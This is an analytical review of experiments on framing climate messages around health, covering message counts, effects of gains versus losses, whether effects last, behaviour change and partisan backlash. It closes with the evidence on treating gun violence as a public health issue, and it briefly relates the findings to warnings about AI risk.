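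"Twice" appears to refer to the number of "attitude shifts", meaning survey questions on which a message made a statistically significant difference compared with no message. The South African figures come from the article above and the Indian ones from AcademicJobs' *Health-Focused Climate Messages Double Public Support in India*.

| Where | Average shifts per health message | Average shifts per other message | Ratio |
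|---|---|---|---|
| All four countries | 5.25 | 2.63 | 2.0 |
| South Africa | 6.9 | 3.75 | 1.8 |
| India | 4 | 3.25 | 1.2 |

These figures are second-hand, from a careers website whose two articles disagree about the overall averages. The averages in the table are more plausible than the Indian article's 10 and 5.25. An average of 10 is hard to believe because Japan's best message produced only seven shifts. For the four countries to average 10, Brazil's health messages would have had to average at least 22 shifts, and the best of them produced 24.

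One type of message can produce twice as many significant results as another without being twice as persuasive. In India, about 400 people read each message. On a question where 60% of people agree, a difference between two groups of that size must be almost 7 points to be statistically significant. If one type of message truly raised agreement by 4 points and another by 6, the first would produce a significant result about 21% of the time and the second about 41% of the time.

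The same threshold affects the individual results that made the news. In South Africa, the share of people who were "very concerned" rose by 10 points after a message about heat and by 7 points after messages about children's health, mental health or food. In India, messages about air pollution and access to healthcare raised demand for urgent action by 7 to 8 points. These effects are larger than most climate messages achieve, and they suggest that concern moved more than policy support did. But when a difference has to reach about 7 points to be reported as a success, the reported successes will be mostly large, and chance will have inflated some of them.

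The choice of questions also gave health messages an advantage. Besides general concern, CORE included questions about whether climate change harms people's health and whether governments should act urgently to prevent that harm. A message about asthma should change answers about health more than a message about nature would, even if both are equally good at building support for solar farms. A fairer count would leave out the health questions or add a similar number about nature and jobs.

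Rankings of the messages are even less informative, because 12 of the 16 were about health. If all 16 had been equally effective, health messages would still have taken all three top places about 39% of the time. They did so in every country except India, where CORE found that the message about jobs and the economy did as well as the one about access to healthcare.

The health frame may also have been more effective because it was less familiar. In Changemakr Asia's *Climate Health Risks Drive Stronger Public Support for Government Action*, CORE's lead researcher, Dustin Gilbreath, says campaigners have used economic arguments "over and over again" and that health is probably newer to some audiences. His view is consistent with Bernauer and McGrath's explanation for their own result. If it is right, the advantage could shrink as more campaigns talk about health.

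The Potential Energy Coalition, a campaign group, ran another study from the same year with more than 83,000 adults in six rich countries, partly funded by the Rockefeller Foundation (2026). The coalition advises campaigners to focus on pollution, health, household costs, energy independence and protecting families. That may be good advice, but because it combines health with four other themes, it doesn't help isolate the effect of health.

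### Health gains and health losses

A message can describe a loss, such as the deaths that pollution will cause, or a gain, such as the lives that clean energy will save. Four studies in Chan and colleagues' review found that participants rated messages about gains more favourably than messages about losses. In one of them, participants found the message about losses more boring, more exaggerated and harder to understand.

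Maibach and colleagues found the same preference in their interviews. Five of the six groups, all except the Alarmed, found the part of the essay about the health benefits of climate policies clearer and more helpful than the part about harm. The gap was widest among the Dismissive. But the essay always presented the benefits after the harm, and people also rated its conclusion more highly than its opening, so they may have just liked the essay more as they read on.

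PHPRU, a British public health research unit, found that more people said they would be more likely to support a climate policy if it was presented as securing benefits than if it was presented as reducing risks. But the unit advised against relying on health alone. It proposed including health and children's wellbeing in a broader message about protecting the essentials of life, such as food, water and the natural world that provides them.

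Most of this research measures which messages people like or predict would persuade them, and it does not show that campaigners should leave out the harm. An experiment with 7,596 Americans tested 360 combinations of messages about climate and health. Information about solutions contributed most to making a message motivating, but the best combination began with the damage that climate change does to air quality, then explained how clean energy would improve health, and ended by saying that most Americans support the change and many are taking action for it. Similarly, university students in a study by Chan and colleagues felt more hope about health gains when they had first read about the threat.

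A message about benefits that omits the threat may leave people wondering why the matter is urgent. Uppalapati and colleagues describe studies in which images of climate solutions made people feel more able to do something but made the issue seem less important, while frightening images held their attention but made them feel less capable. In a later study in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, however, images of climate damage upset people but also had a positive influence on their behaviour and made them keener to learn more.

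Campbell and colleagues report that clean energy and better-designed communities are the most compelling examples of benefits. Both could bring improvements that people would notice near home, such as cleaner air or a safer walk to school. A policy whose only health benefit is preventing a disaster offers no such improvement, and these experiments provide little guidance on how people would respond to it.

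### The study of a catastrophic message

Chan and colleagues also warn that a health message may lose some of its effect if it is too catastrophic. They base this on one experiment, by Joshi (2022), which was about biodiversity loss rather than climate change. Joshi wrote two versions of a message presenting biodiversity loss as a public health risk. Both contained the same facts, but one stressed the danger to health in more catastrophic terms, and people who read it perceived less threat than people who read the calmer version.

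At least two explanations are plausible. People sometimes avoid or dismiss a frightening message to protect themselves, and Chan and colleagues suggest this reaction may explain some other disappointing results for health messages. Alternatively, readers may have thought the text was exaggerated and trusted it less. This would be especially likely with biodiversity, since few people see a vanishing species as a danger to their own health. They might find strong language more believable about a virus or a nuclear weapon.

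Both versions in Joshi's experiment used a health frame, so the result is about tone. It does not show that the catastrophic version left people less worried than reading nothing would have. A single unexpected finding could also be due to chance. The result is a good reason for anyone planning to warn the public about human extinction to test a calmer version of the message first, but it is not enough to conclude that such warnings backfire.

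## Do the effects last, survive opposing messages and change behaviour?

Most experiments on health frames, as Chan and colleagues note, recorded only people's immediate answers to a single message. Campaigners need effects that last, because a law can take years to pass, and that survive the messages its opponents put out. They also need people to act, because legislators can respond to letters and petitions but not to worries that people keep to themselves. A few studies have looked for such effects, and most have found little.

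### How much remains after two or three weeks

Kotcher's survey experiment, run in the winter of 2017, has the most useful follow-up. 1,853 Americans read eight short essays about the health effects of global warming, roughly 1,200 words in total, while a control group of 401 read nothing. Two to three weeks later, 59% of the participants answered the survey questions again.

| Belief | Points on the scale | Change in readers' answers right after reading | Readers' lead over the control group 2–3 weeks later |
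|---|---|---|---|
| How bad global warming is for health | 11 | +0.53 | +0.22 (±0.33) |
| Certainty about that answer | 7 | +0.18 | +0.34 (±0.24) |
| Harm expected to oneself | 4 | +0.14 | +0.08 (±0.12) |
| Worry | 4 | +0.10 | 0.00 (±0.10) |
| Harm expected to future generations | 4 | +0.05 | +0.02 (±0.10) |
| Personal importance of the issue | 5 | +0.02 | +0.02 (±0.10) |
| Governments should do more | 7 | Not asked | −0.05 (±0.24) |

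The figures in brackets are margins of error, calculated from the published standard errors. The groups still clearly differed only in certainty. Average worry was identical, so its small initial rise had probably faded.

Roughly half of the initial effect may have lasted for two other beliefs (how bad global warming is for health and how much it will harm the reader). But only 227 people from the control group returned, so the data are equally consistent with none of it lasting. Of the last two columns, one measures a change in the same people's answers and the other measures a gap between two groups, which may be why certainty appears to have grown.

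The question closest to policy support was whether the president, Congress and other authorities should do more to protect people from health problems caused by global warming. People who had read the essays supported this no more than the control group did. The researchers had not asked this question on the first day, so the essays may have raised support briefly or not at all. A few differences remained within particular political groups, but with seven beliefs compared across five groups, chance alone would produce one or two.

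A second, larger follow-up was no more encouraging. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of encouraging Americans to take political and financial action on climate change, one of them a health message. They contacted participants again after two weeks and found no difference between the control group and any other group. Only about a quarter replied, which left roughly 450 people per group and a margin of error of 4 or 5 percentage points, so many small effects could have lasted without being detected. The largest initial effect, a rise of 10 points, would probably have been detected if it had lasted in full.

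Both studies tested the effect of seeing a message once. Real campaigns repeat their messages for months, which might sustain an effect that a single exposure can't. Chan and colleagues list repeated exposure among the topics that still need research.

### When the other side replies

McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, tested a health frame against a counter-frame, an opposing message shown with or after the first. They recruited 1,591 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each one of ten invented news articles. The control article briefly mentioned a United Nations climate report and calls to cut emissions. Other versions added about 300 words arguing that cuts would benefit public health, the economy or national security, or would fulfil the Christian duty to care for creation.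 Half of the articles ended with 142 words summarising the usual claims of people who deny climate change.

Participants then rated how policies to cut emissions would affect public health, from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). The health article raised this rating by 0.36 points. When the denial text followed it, the rise was 0.21 points and no longer statistically significant.

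The experiment does not show that the denial text cancelled the health message, which may have lost much of its effect or none. The two effects differ by 0.15 points, and McCright and colleagues report that this difference could easily be due to chance.

The economic and security articles did better on their own questions, raising ratings by 1.16 and 1.00 points alone and by 0.83 and 0.66 points with the denial text. This may be because those ratings had more room to rise. The published regression results imply that people who read only the control article already rated the policies at about 5.4 out of 7 for health, compared with about 4, the neutral point, for the economy.

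A more serious problem is that the health article had no significant effect on broader views, including belief in climate change, awareness of its consequences and support for cutting emissions, even when readers saw no opposing message. Of the four positive articles, only the economic one raised support for cuts. The health article therefore produced no detectable gain in policy support that an opposing message could have reversed.

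The denial text did change these broader views, mainly among conservatives. According to the regression results, it lowered support for cutting emissions by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale among extremely conservative participants, 0.3 among moderates and almost nothing among liberals. The sample was more liberal than the US population, so the average drop would probably have been larger nationally.

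Uppalapati and colleagues summarise the study by McCright and colleagues as showing that the health frame did not withstand denial, especially among conservatives. This overstates the results. The study found that conservatives reacted more strongly to the denial text, but it did not report whether the health message in particular lost more of its effect among them.

Campaigners might do better to mention their opponents before those opponents respond. In one experiment Chan and colleagues describe, a health message won more support for climate policy when it also described how fossil fuel executives and politicians had hidden the truth about climate change. Participants did not then read a reply from those opponents, so the experiment does not show that the tactic protects against one. The tactic also did not make people more likely to act.

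### Protecting oneself and signing petitions

In the review by Chan and colleagues, 24 studies looked at behaviour, but only ten of them recorded what people did rather than what they said they would do. Messages about the health effects of air pollution led people to protect themselves, for example by checking air quality or closing windows. But for climate advocacy, such as signing petitions, health messages did no better than environmental messages in four studies and worse in two.

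The four studies that found no difference measured different kinds of behaviour. In one, people chose which statements to repost on a simulated social network. In another, the participants were 335 members of the Canadian Parliament, and researchers counted their Twitter posts. Only the other two tested whether ordinary people would take a step such as clicking a link to sign a petition, and in both, the health message did no better than no message.

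Chan and colleagues suggest that health messages work best when the benefit is quick and visible. Closing a window on a smoggy day gives someone cleaner air within minutes, while a person who signs a petition may never notice any improvement in their own health, even if the petition succeeds. This explanation fits the results, but they present it as a hypothesis that still needs a direct test.

### Why a health warning might discourage action

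Both studies in which advocacy fell come from one paper by the political scientists Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline. Their messages about personal health risks made people more concerned about climate change but less likely to act. They suggest that a health warning reminds people who are ill, or caring for someone who is, of how little time and energy they have, so these people feel they have less to spare and are less willing to devote it to politics.

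In *When Does Self-Interest Motivate Political Engagement?*, Levine and Kline tested this idea in two further experiments. In May 2016, they and an environmental group emailed about 100,000 women over 30 on a list of people interested in good causes. Each woman received one of three versions of a request to sign a clean energy petition. One made the basic case, another added the risks of climate change, and the third added the health benefits of clean energy.

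The email experiment could not show which of the women had health problems, so Levine and Kline surveyed 526 people using similar texts. They asked participants whether they or a relative living with them had had a health emergency in the past year, and whether they would join the mailing list of 350.org, a climate campaign group.

| Message | Signed the petition (email) | Agreed to join, recent health emergency (survey) | Agreed to join, no recent emergency (survey) |
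|---|---|---|---|
| Clean energy only | 0.96% | 34.9% | 18.8% |
| With risks added | 0.80% | 18.2% | 25.2% |
| With health benefits added | 1.09% | 36.8% | 32.3% |

The risk message cut signatures by about a sixth. In the survey, it lowered willingness to join only among people with a recent health emergency, as the explanation predicts. Across all participants, both added texts raised concern by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

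The survey is weak evidence for the theory. About 216 people reported a health emergency, or roughly 72 per message, so the fall from 34.9% to 18.2% amounts to about 12 people. Part of that fall may come from an unusual control group. Among people who read only the basic message, those with a health emergency were almost twice as willing to join as those without one. Levine and Kline acknowledge this difference and leave it for later research.

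Levine and Kline also did not ask people whether they felt short of time, money or energy. The closest question was whether climate change made them anxious about their own material well-being. Among people with a health emergency, the answers were much the same whether or not they had read about the risks. Levine and Kline cite this result as evidence that a gloomy tone did not put people off. But it also fits poorly with their own theory, since a reminder that made people feel poorer might be expected to make them more anxious about their material well-being.

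Another doubt is that the "risks to health" email was closer to a general warning about climate change than to a health message. It mentioned rising seas, droughts, floods, and food and water shortages, but referred directly to health only in a phrase about "health issues that come with high temperatures". The benefits email was more plainly about health and attracted the most signatures, although its lead over the basic message was not quite statistically significant.

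In a later paper, *Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism* (2019), Levine and Kline present the email experiment as a comparison between losses and gains. Pacific Standard's *Fear-Based Climate Appeals Can Be Counterproductive* does the same. This description fits the emails better than the earlier one. The experiment is fairly good evidence that promising benefits can win more signatures than warning of harm, but it is poor evidence that talking about health discourages people.

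Other research on tone gives no reason to prefer warnings. Christopher Mann and colleagues ran four field experiments for *Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?* Three of the experiments used phone calls asking people to contact elected officials. According to LSE's *New evidence suggests that going negative does not motivate political action* (2019), negative messages were no more effective than positive ones. The falls in advocacy could also have happened because people avoided a frightening message, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

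Levine and Kline argue in *Why Climate Change Rhetoric Simultaneously Succeeds and Fails* that personal relevance makes people "turn inward", and they suggest moral arguments or appeals to a shared identity instead. Uppalapati and colleagues similarly advise talking about the health of the whole population and what it would gain from climate policy. A study by Dasandi and colleagues provides some evidence for this approach, as describing climate change as a global problem raised support for policy and describing it as an individual one lowered it. But changing "you" to "we" is probably not enough, because the 2016 risk email already spoke of the dangers "we" face and signatures still fell.

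### Letters and donations in two large comparisons

In a 2026 test of short climate messages by Voelkel and colleagues, some messages shifted attitudes but none increased donations. The researchers' summary gives no separate result for a health message, so the study is evidence about such messages in general. It suggests that the gap between opinion and action is not limited to health messages.

The comparison by Goldwert and colleagues included a health message that called climate change the biggest global health threat of the century and listed harms such as heat stress, allergies, air pollution and infectious disease. The 31,324 participants either completed one of 17 short online interventions (texts, videos and writing exercises) or watched an unrelated video about tying knots. They could then write to their representative, and the researchers delivered the letters. They could also donate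 money from the researchers to an environmental organisation.

The health message was not among the top two for any of the three main outcomes, which were political action, financial action and raising public awareness. It appeared to increase financial action, but the result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for making 68 comparisons, about three of which would look significant by chance alone. A message about the benefits of climate policy, including economic growth and better health, did no better than the video about knots on any outcome. Earlier studies found that people say they prefer to hear about benefits, but hearing about them may not make people more likely to act.

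Other messages did change behaviour. Presenting climate action as patriotic increased letter-writing the most, raising the share of people who wrote from 41% to about 47%. An appeal to keep America's natural places pure increased donations the most. The most consistent intervention described successful campaigns and the pleasure of taking part in them. It raised scores for public awareness by 10 points and for political action by 6.

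These increases would probably be smaller outside a survey. Four in ten people in the control group wrote a letter when invited to in a paid survey, whereas fewer than one in a hundred women signed the petition that Levine and Kline emailed to them. People also give away a researcher's money more easily than their own, which may help explain why some of these messages raised donations while none of Voelkel and colleagues' messages did.

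The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the health message. Many of the most effective interventions discussed collective action directly, and several asked people to write about it, so they were closer to the behaviour the researchers measured. A health message that also gave examples of successful campaigns might do better. However, adding solutions to a warning does not guarantee a stronger effect. An intervention that combined the threat of climate change, its injustice and the possibility of solving it was less effective than the one that combined successful campaigns with positive emotions.

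## Does a health frame cause a backlash or widen party divides?

Campaigners who adopt a health frame often hope to reach people who reject other arguments, but they risk annoying them and making them more opposed. The best-known evidence that a health message can backfire this way comes from one small experiment on climate change. Larger studies of persuasion have rarely found a group becoming more opposed after seeing a message, although some have found one political group responding more than another.

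### Backlash and polarisation

Backlash means an audience moves away from the position a message argues for. Polarisation means the gap between political groups widens, which can happen without backlash. In the invented example below, two parties of equal size answer a question about a clean energy law.

| Invented result | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
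| No message | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 60% |
| Republicans move away from the message | 84% | 36% | 48 points | 60% |
| Only Democrats move | 84% | 40% | 44 points | 62% |
| Both move towards it, Democrats further | 86% | 42% | 44 points | 64% |
| Both move towards it, Republicans further | 82% | 46% | 36 points | 64% |

When Republican support falls, it cancels out the rise among Democrats, so a researcher who looked only at overall support would conclude that the message had no effect. The gap between the parties grows to 44 points both when Republicans ignore the message and when it persuades a few of them. A campaigner who needs a simple majority might be content with either of those results, but would want to know about a backlash among Republicans.

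Researchers usually look for such differences by testing for a statistical interaction, meaning that a message affected one group differently from another. With enough participants, all four messages in the example would show an interaction, but only one caused a backlash. To show backlash, a researcher has to compare Republicans who read the message with Republicans who did not. Comparing two messages is not enough, because a health message might persuade Republicans less than an economic one but still persuade them.

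### Local and distant victims

For *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, Hart and Nisbet (2012) recruited 240 adults at shopping malls in a rural part of upstate New York. A third of them read nothing. The others read an invented news story about how climate change could make people who work outdoors more likely to catch diseases such as West Nile virus. The story included the names and photographs of eight farmers at risk, who lived in upstate New York in one version and in Georgia or France in the other. Both versions used the same photographs, and neither mentioned a party or a politician.

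Participants then said how far they agreed with raising taxes on heavy emitters, with regulating them more, and with a statement that concern about climate change is unwarranted. Hart and Nisbet combined the answers into a policy support score from 3 to 21. Neither story had a detectable effect on the average score, but the effect differed by party. The table gives the change in score compared with reading nothing, calculated from the published regression results.

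| Reader | Story about local farmers | Story about distant farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Average participant | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Republican | −0.4 | −1.7 |

The partisans in the table are one standard deviation above or below the average on a seven-point scale of party loyalty. The margin of error for them is roughly 1.6 points. The distant story lowered Republicans' support by about 0.4 standard deviations, a large effect for a short text, but the fall only just exceeds its margin of error.

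The drop in Republicans' support after they read the local story could easily be due to chance. In their results, Hart and Nisbet report that reading a story lowered Republicans' support, without separating the two versions. But in their discussion, they write that the local story did not change Republicans' support, which fits the numbers better.

Even the contrast between the two stories is uncertain, because the 1.3-point difference among Republicans is also within the margin of error. Hart and Nisbet's main evidence for the contrast is indirect. They asked readers how much they identified with the farmers. Democrats identified equally with both sets of farmers, but independents and Republicans identified less with the distant ones, and people who identified less with the farmers supported climate policy less.

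Hart and Nisbet attribute this to motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret information in ways that protect one's existing views. In their view, Republicans treated the farmers' distance as a reason to dismiss the story. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to identify with a farmer, so people's reactions to the story may have affected how much they identified with the farmers, rather than the reverse. Someone irritated by an article about climate change might be less willing to say that the people in it are "like me".

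In their review, Uppalapati and colleagues describe the distant victims as living outside the United States, but some lived in the U.S. state of Georgia. Because Hart and Nisbet combined the Georgia and France versions, their results do not show whether Republicans reacted to foreigners in particular or to anyone far away.

A more basic problem is that both stories were about health. Without a similar climate story on another subject, such as dying forests, nobody can tell whether Republicans objected to the health argument or would have objected to any article about climate change. The experiment is evidence that a health frame does not always prevent backlash against a climate message, but not that the frame caused the backlash.

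Hart and Nisbet also cite a study by Gollust, Lantz and Ubel (2009), in which messages about the social causes of diabetes widened the divide between Republicans and Democrats over preventing the disease. Diabetes is a medical problem, so this shows that even a health issue can divide the parties. The messages may have had this effect because blaming social conditions for a disease implies that the government should change them, which many Republicans oppose for other reasons.

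No one appears to have directly replicated the experiment with the farmers. A replication would be valuable because the original included few Republicans. Judging by the average and spread of party scores, about a third of the sample leaned Republican, or roughly 25 people in each group. The estimate for Republicans also comes from a straight line fitted to everyone's answers, and in a sample this small, a handful of unusual answers can change the line's slope a lot.

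### Resistance to other frames

If Republicans object to climate messages in general, changing the theme may not help. *Boomerangs versus Javelins* (Zhou, 2016) describes a March 2014 experiment with 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents. Most read a paragraph linking climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or preparation for natural disasters. Each paragraph ended with a call for action from an invented politician, either a Democrat or a Republican former congressman. The control group read one sentence asking them to think of climate change as a political issue.

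None of the eight combinations persuaded participants. Overall, people who read a paragraph were more opposed to government action than the control group, less willing to act themselves and more certain of their opinions. These effects were two to three times as large among the third of participants most interested in politics, and there was little sign of them among people with low interest. Zhou suggests that people who follow politics closely are quicker to recognise which side a message comes from and better at arguing against it.

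The results look more consistent than they are, because all eight messages were compared with the same control group. If the nine groups were about equal in size, the control group had about 53 people, of whom about 18 were highly interested in politics. If those 18 happened to be unusually supportive of climate policy, all eight messages would seem to backfire.

Zhou did not test a health message, and a politician's call to action is quite different from a doctor's explanation of heatstroke. An earlier experiment did compare health with security, and its security article angered some people who doubted climate change. Zhou advised campaigners to spend less effort on committed opponents and more on Democrats and independents who are not yet engaged. That advice would also apply to a health campaign if opponents proved equally hard to persuade.

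More recent evidence also suggests that reframing has limits but doesn't cause a backlash. A 2016 study found that conservatives became more favourable to environmental protection when appeals drew on values such as loyalty and purity. Voit and colleagues failed to replicate this in 2026, according to *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. In two studies, appeals to conservative values did not bridge the divide between liberals and conservatives.

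### Evidence that backlash is rare

The idea that facts often backfire became popular after a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In that study, conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them (Poynter, 2016). Later researchers and journalists relied on this result far more than the evidence justified, according to *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021). Most research now suggests that corrections make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

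Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017) is the largest challenge to the idea that corrections backfire. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected misleading claims by American politicians on 52 issues, many of which bitterly divided the parties. No correction reliably made people believe the false claim more. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

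Those experiments were about facts, and a person can accept a fact without changing their mind about a policy. A Republican might accept that heatwaves are killing more people but still oppose a carbon tax. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) studied opinions more directly, so it is more relevant to whether a health frame backfires.

Guess and Coppock first asked people for their views on an issue. They later randomly assigned them to see evidence or arguments for one side, for the other, or a mixed or neutral selection. They ran three such experiments:

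- In June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, 2,122 Americans took part in an experiment on gun control. Evidence that gun laws work did not make opponents of gun control more hostile to it. Evidence that they fail reduced support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who had favoured them.
- In an experiment on the minimum wage, people watched short videos. Those who had opposed an increase became more favourable after two videos in support of one, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale compared with people who saw one video from each side.
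- In an experiment on the death penalty, supporters and opponents read invented studies of whether executions deter crime. Two studies showing that they do, rather than two showing the reverse, raised belief in deterrence by about a point on a seven-point scale in both groups.

Guess and Coppock (2020) estimated 24 effects for supporters and opponents, and 23 were in the direction of the information. In the two experiments with follow-up surveys, the effects were weaker but still present after at least ten days. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects the number of participants to 1,169 in the minimum wage experiment and 686 in the death penalty experiment, and leaves the conclusions unchanged.

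In the death penalty experiment, the same change in evidence raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among people who already favoured it and by about 0.23 points among opponents. This widened the gap between the two groups, even though both moved in the same direction.

These experiments don't rule out that some people reacted against the information. Researchers can't observe how the same person would have answered without it, so they compare group averages, which can hide a few people who moved away from it among many who moved towards it. The gun control experiment could also have missed a small backlash among opponents, because the margin of error for their support for stricter laws was about 8 percentage points.

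### What conservatives did in 60 countries

Large comparisons of climate messages have found similarly small political differences in attitudes. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment with 51,224 people in 60 countries. The experiment compared 11 messages and exercises, none of which used a health frame, with a control condition that had no climate message.

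The effects on belief in climate change did not differ significantly between the more liberal and more conservative halves of each country's sample. Reading about successful collective action, writing a letter to a child in the future and writing a letter from one's future self each raised support for climate policy in both halves. Only a set of gloomy facts about the effects of climate change lowered conservatives' support. Its effect differed between the two halves by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, and one such difference among 11 comparisons could easily be due to chance. But the result is still relevant to anyone planning a warning about mass death.

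The pattern was different for behaviour. Participants could have real trees planted by doing a tedious number-checking task. Without a climate message, conservatives earned as many trees as liberals, about five each out of a possible eight. Eight of the 11 interventions reduced the number that conservatives earned, and none increased it. Four of those eight also reduced the number that liberals earned.

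Fatigue may explain part of the fall, since for most interventions, people who spent longer on them did less of the task afterwards. But after Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues adjusted for time spent, conservatives still reacted more negatively than liberals to six interventions. The researchers suggest that conservatives may be less willing to plant trees when tree planting is presented as a solution to climate change. If so, a message can improve someone's stated opinion while discouraging an action they would have taken for other reasons.

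### Why the studies disagree

Sample size probably explains some of the conflict, since small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect. Hart and Nisbet reduced this problem by using the whole sample to estimate the effect of party, but their estimate still relied on few Republicans.

Guess and Coppock warn that researchers who search many subgroups can also find a backlash by chance. That criticism applies less to Hart and Nisbet, who hypothesized in advance that Republicans would react against messages about distant victims.

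Strong political identity is another possible explanation. It fits Zhou's results for people who follow politics closely, but Guess and Coppock found no backlash when they looked separately at partisans, people with extreme views and people who considered the issue important. Identity may matter more when a message makes people feel that their side is under attack. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that people might react differently in a heated argument than when reading a dry summary of research.

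A message may feel like an attack because of who delivers it. ZME Science (2020) describes an experiment on climate policy in which Republican voters moved towards positions that Republican leaders supported and away from those that Democratic leaders supported. Democratic voters did not consistently do the same, perhaps because most already supported climate policy. If the messenger is the problem, opponents can accept new information but resist a rival party. That doesn't explain every result, since the Republican politician in Zhou's study did no better than the Democrat, and Hart and Nisbet's story mentioned no politician.

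Rode et al. (2022) summarise an unresolved dispute over whether even a simple message that most climate scientists agree about climate change provokes reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is trying to control their opinions. One group found that reactance reduced policy support among Republicans and independents who doubted climate change. Another argued that the message does not cause reactance, but found that conservatives considered it more manipulative than liberals did.

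A health message seems unlikely to turn a large part of the public against a policy. A backlash among strongly committed opponents is more plausible, particularly if they associate the message with the other party. The most common cause of a wider party divide may be that supporters learn from a message while opponents ignore it.

Uppalapati and colleagues report from surveys of Americans that most of the Six Americas groups learned a good deal about climate change and health between 2014 and 2020, while the Doubtful and the Dismissive learned little or nothing. The groups therefore grew further apart in what they knew about the subject, but there was no sign that the sceptics had reacted against the information.

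### Is health still neutral ground?

Health may be common ground because people of every political view want to avoid illness. Uppalapati and colleagues cite several studies that support this idea. Positive health messages raised support for climate policy among conservatives, or among people who were less concerned about the climate, in the United States, the United Kingdom and China. People across the political spectrum also agreed that the most worrying effect of air pollution from fossil fuels was damage to the brains of babies, young children and older adults.

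In one of those studies, Hart and Feldman found that American conservatives were more likely to support clean energy policies justified by air pollution than by climate change. This may have been as much because the message left out "climate change", a phrase Republicans associate with Democrats, as because it mentioned health. Campaigners can leave out climate change when they argue for closing a power station, because closing it also reduces ordinary pollution. That approach doesn't help with a message about catastrophic AI risk, because the disputed risk is the subject of the message.

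Health concerns can also follow political lines. Casson, Cameron and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptions of the health impacts of climate change among Canadians*, surveyed 3,014 people in December 2020. Concern about the health effects of climate change was highest among people on the left, lower among those in the centre and lowest among those on the right. Concern about its effects on national security did not differ in this way.

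That result suggests that people had already made the health effects part of their wider views on climate change. It does not show that security is the better argument, because Canadians were less concerned about national security overall and the survey did not test whether either argument persuaded anyone. The survey also took place during the second wave of COVID-19, when health was unusually prominent in politics, and only 13% of the people invited took part.

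The pandemic may have weakened the other advantage of a health frame, the credibility of its messengers. In an international survey taken after the pandemic, Cologna et al. (2025) found lower trust in scientists among conservatives and among people with science-populist attitudes, who tend to set the common sense of ordinary people against an academic elite. The survey does not show that the pandemic caused these differences. Trust in scientists is also only a rough guide to trust in doctors.

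People may also trust their own doctor, a medical association and a government health agency to different degrees. A family doctor can earn a patient's trust over years of contact. An agency issues rules, and the governing party usually chooses its leaders, so trust in it can change after an election. Evidence that people trust doctors is therefore a poor reason to expect them to trust a health ministry's warning about AI.

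Six US physician groups have already clashed with a Republican administration over AI by objecting to Kennedy's remark about second opinions. If they later warned about catastrophic AI risk, some Republicans might see the warning as another attack on the administration, or as doctors protecting their jobs.

Cologna et al. also found that 83% of respondents wanted scientists to communicate with the public, so lower trust does not mean people want experts to keep quiet. The researchers recommend being open about funding and data, listening to feedback and avoiding a top-down style. A doctor speaking about AI could follow this advice by explaining which claims rest on medical knowledge and which come from computer scientists.

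A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of the health argument from that of the messenger. Researchers would give several groups the same text about AI and health, attributed to a doctor, an AI engineer, a health agency or nobody, depending on the group. Another group would read nothing. If Republicans agreed more with the argument after reading the unsigned text but less after reading the doctor's version, campaigners could keep the argument and change the messenger. If every version made them agree less, a new messenger would probably not be enough.

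## Has calling gun violence a public health problem changed opinion?

There is little evidence that calling gun violence a public health problem has changed opinion. No published experiment appears to have compared a health emphasis with a crime or rights emphasis while keeping the facts about guns the same. Gun owners' support for background checks barely changed during several years when American doctors campaigned for a health approach. The closest experiments suggest that warnings about injury raise concern only briefly, and that gun owners respond better to messages that respect their decision to own a gun.

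### What the health frame replaces

Americans usually argue about guns in terms of crime, rights or mental illness. People who see a crime problem want the police to stop the culprits. Those concerned about rights worry about laws that would stop innocent people from defending their families. Those who blame mental illness want people who are ill to get treatment or be kept away from guns. A public health frame treats the injury as the problem, whoever pulled the trigger, so it covers suicides and accidents as well as murders.

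Ranney, who set out the public health approach for the US Senate in 2023, became interested in the subject after a law enforcement officer's son killed himself with a parent's gun. Ranney began to ask why doctors tried to prevent heart disease but not gunshot wounds. In 2018, Ranney and nearly 40,000 other health workers declared that gun violence was "our lane".

Ranney told senators that treating gun injuries as an epidemic could break the political deadlock. Ranney argued that this approach would shift attention from criminal justice to reducing harm, which makes more solutions possible, and that it "inherently builds coalitions". The comparison with car crashes only partly supports this hope. Ranney stressed that the road safety campaign did not take away anyone's rights, but speed limits are compulsory, so a gun owner who fears regulation may find the comparison alarming. The fall in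 road deaths also does not show whether calling crashes a health problem made drivers more willing to accept safety measures.

Ranney also wanted to correct misconceptions about mental illness. People with serious mental illness are more often victims of violence than perpetrators, and a history of violence or substance use predicts gun homicide better than a diagnosis does. Mental illness is much more clearly linked to suicide, so Ranney wants doctors to ask depressed patients whether they have access to a gun.

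### Safety against rights

The nearest thing to a direct comparison is a telephone survey in Kansas in spring 1999, reported in *Gun Policy, Opinion, Tragedy, and Blame Attribution* (Haider-Markel and Joslyn, 2001). The researchers randomly assigned people to hear one of two arguments about laws allowing citizens to carry concealed handguns: that law-abiding people have a right to protect themselves, or that such laws threaten public safety because almost anyone could carry a gun almost anywhere, even onto school grounds. After adjusting for gun ownership, party and other differences, they estimated that 60% of people who heard the safety argument would strongly oppose the law, compared with 41% of those who heard the rights argument.

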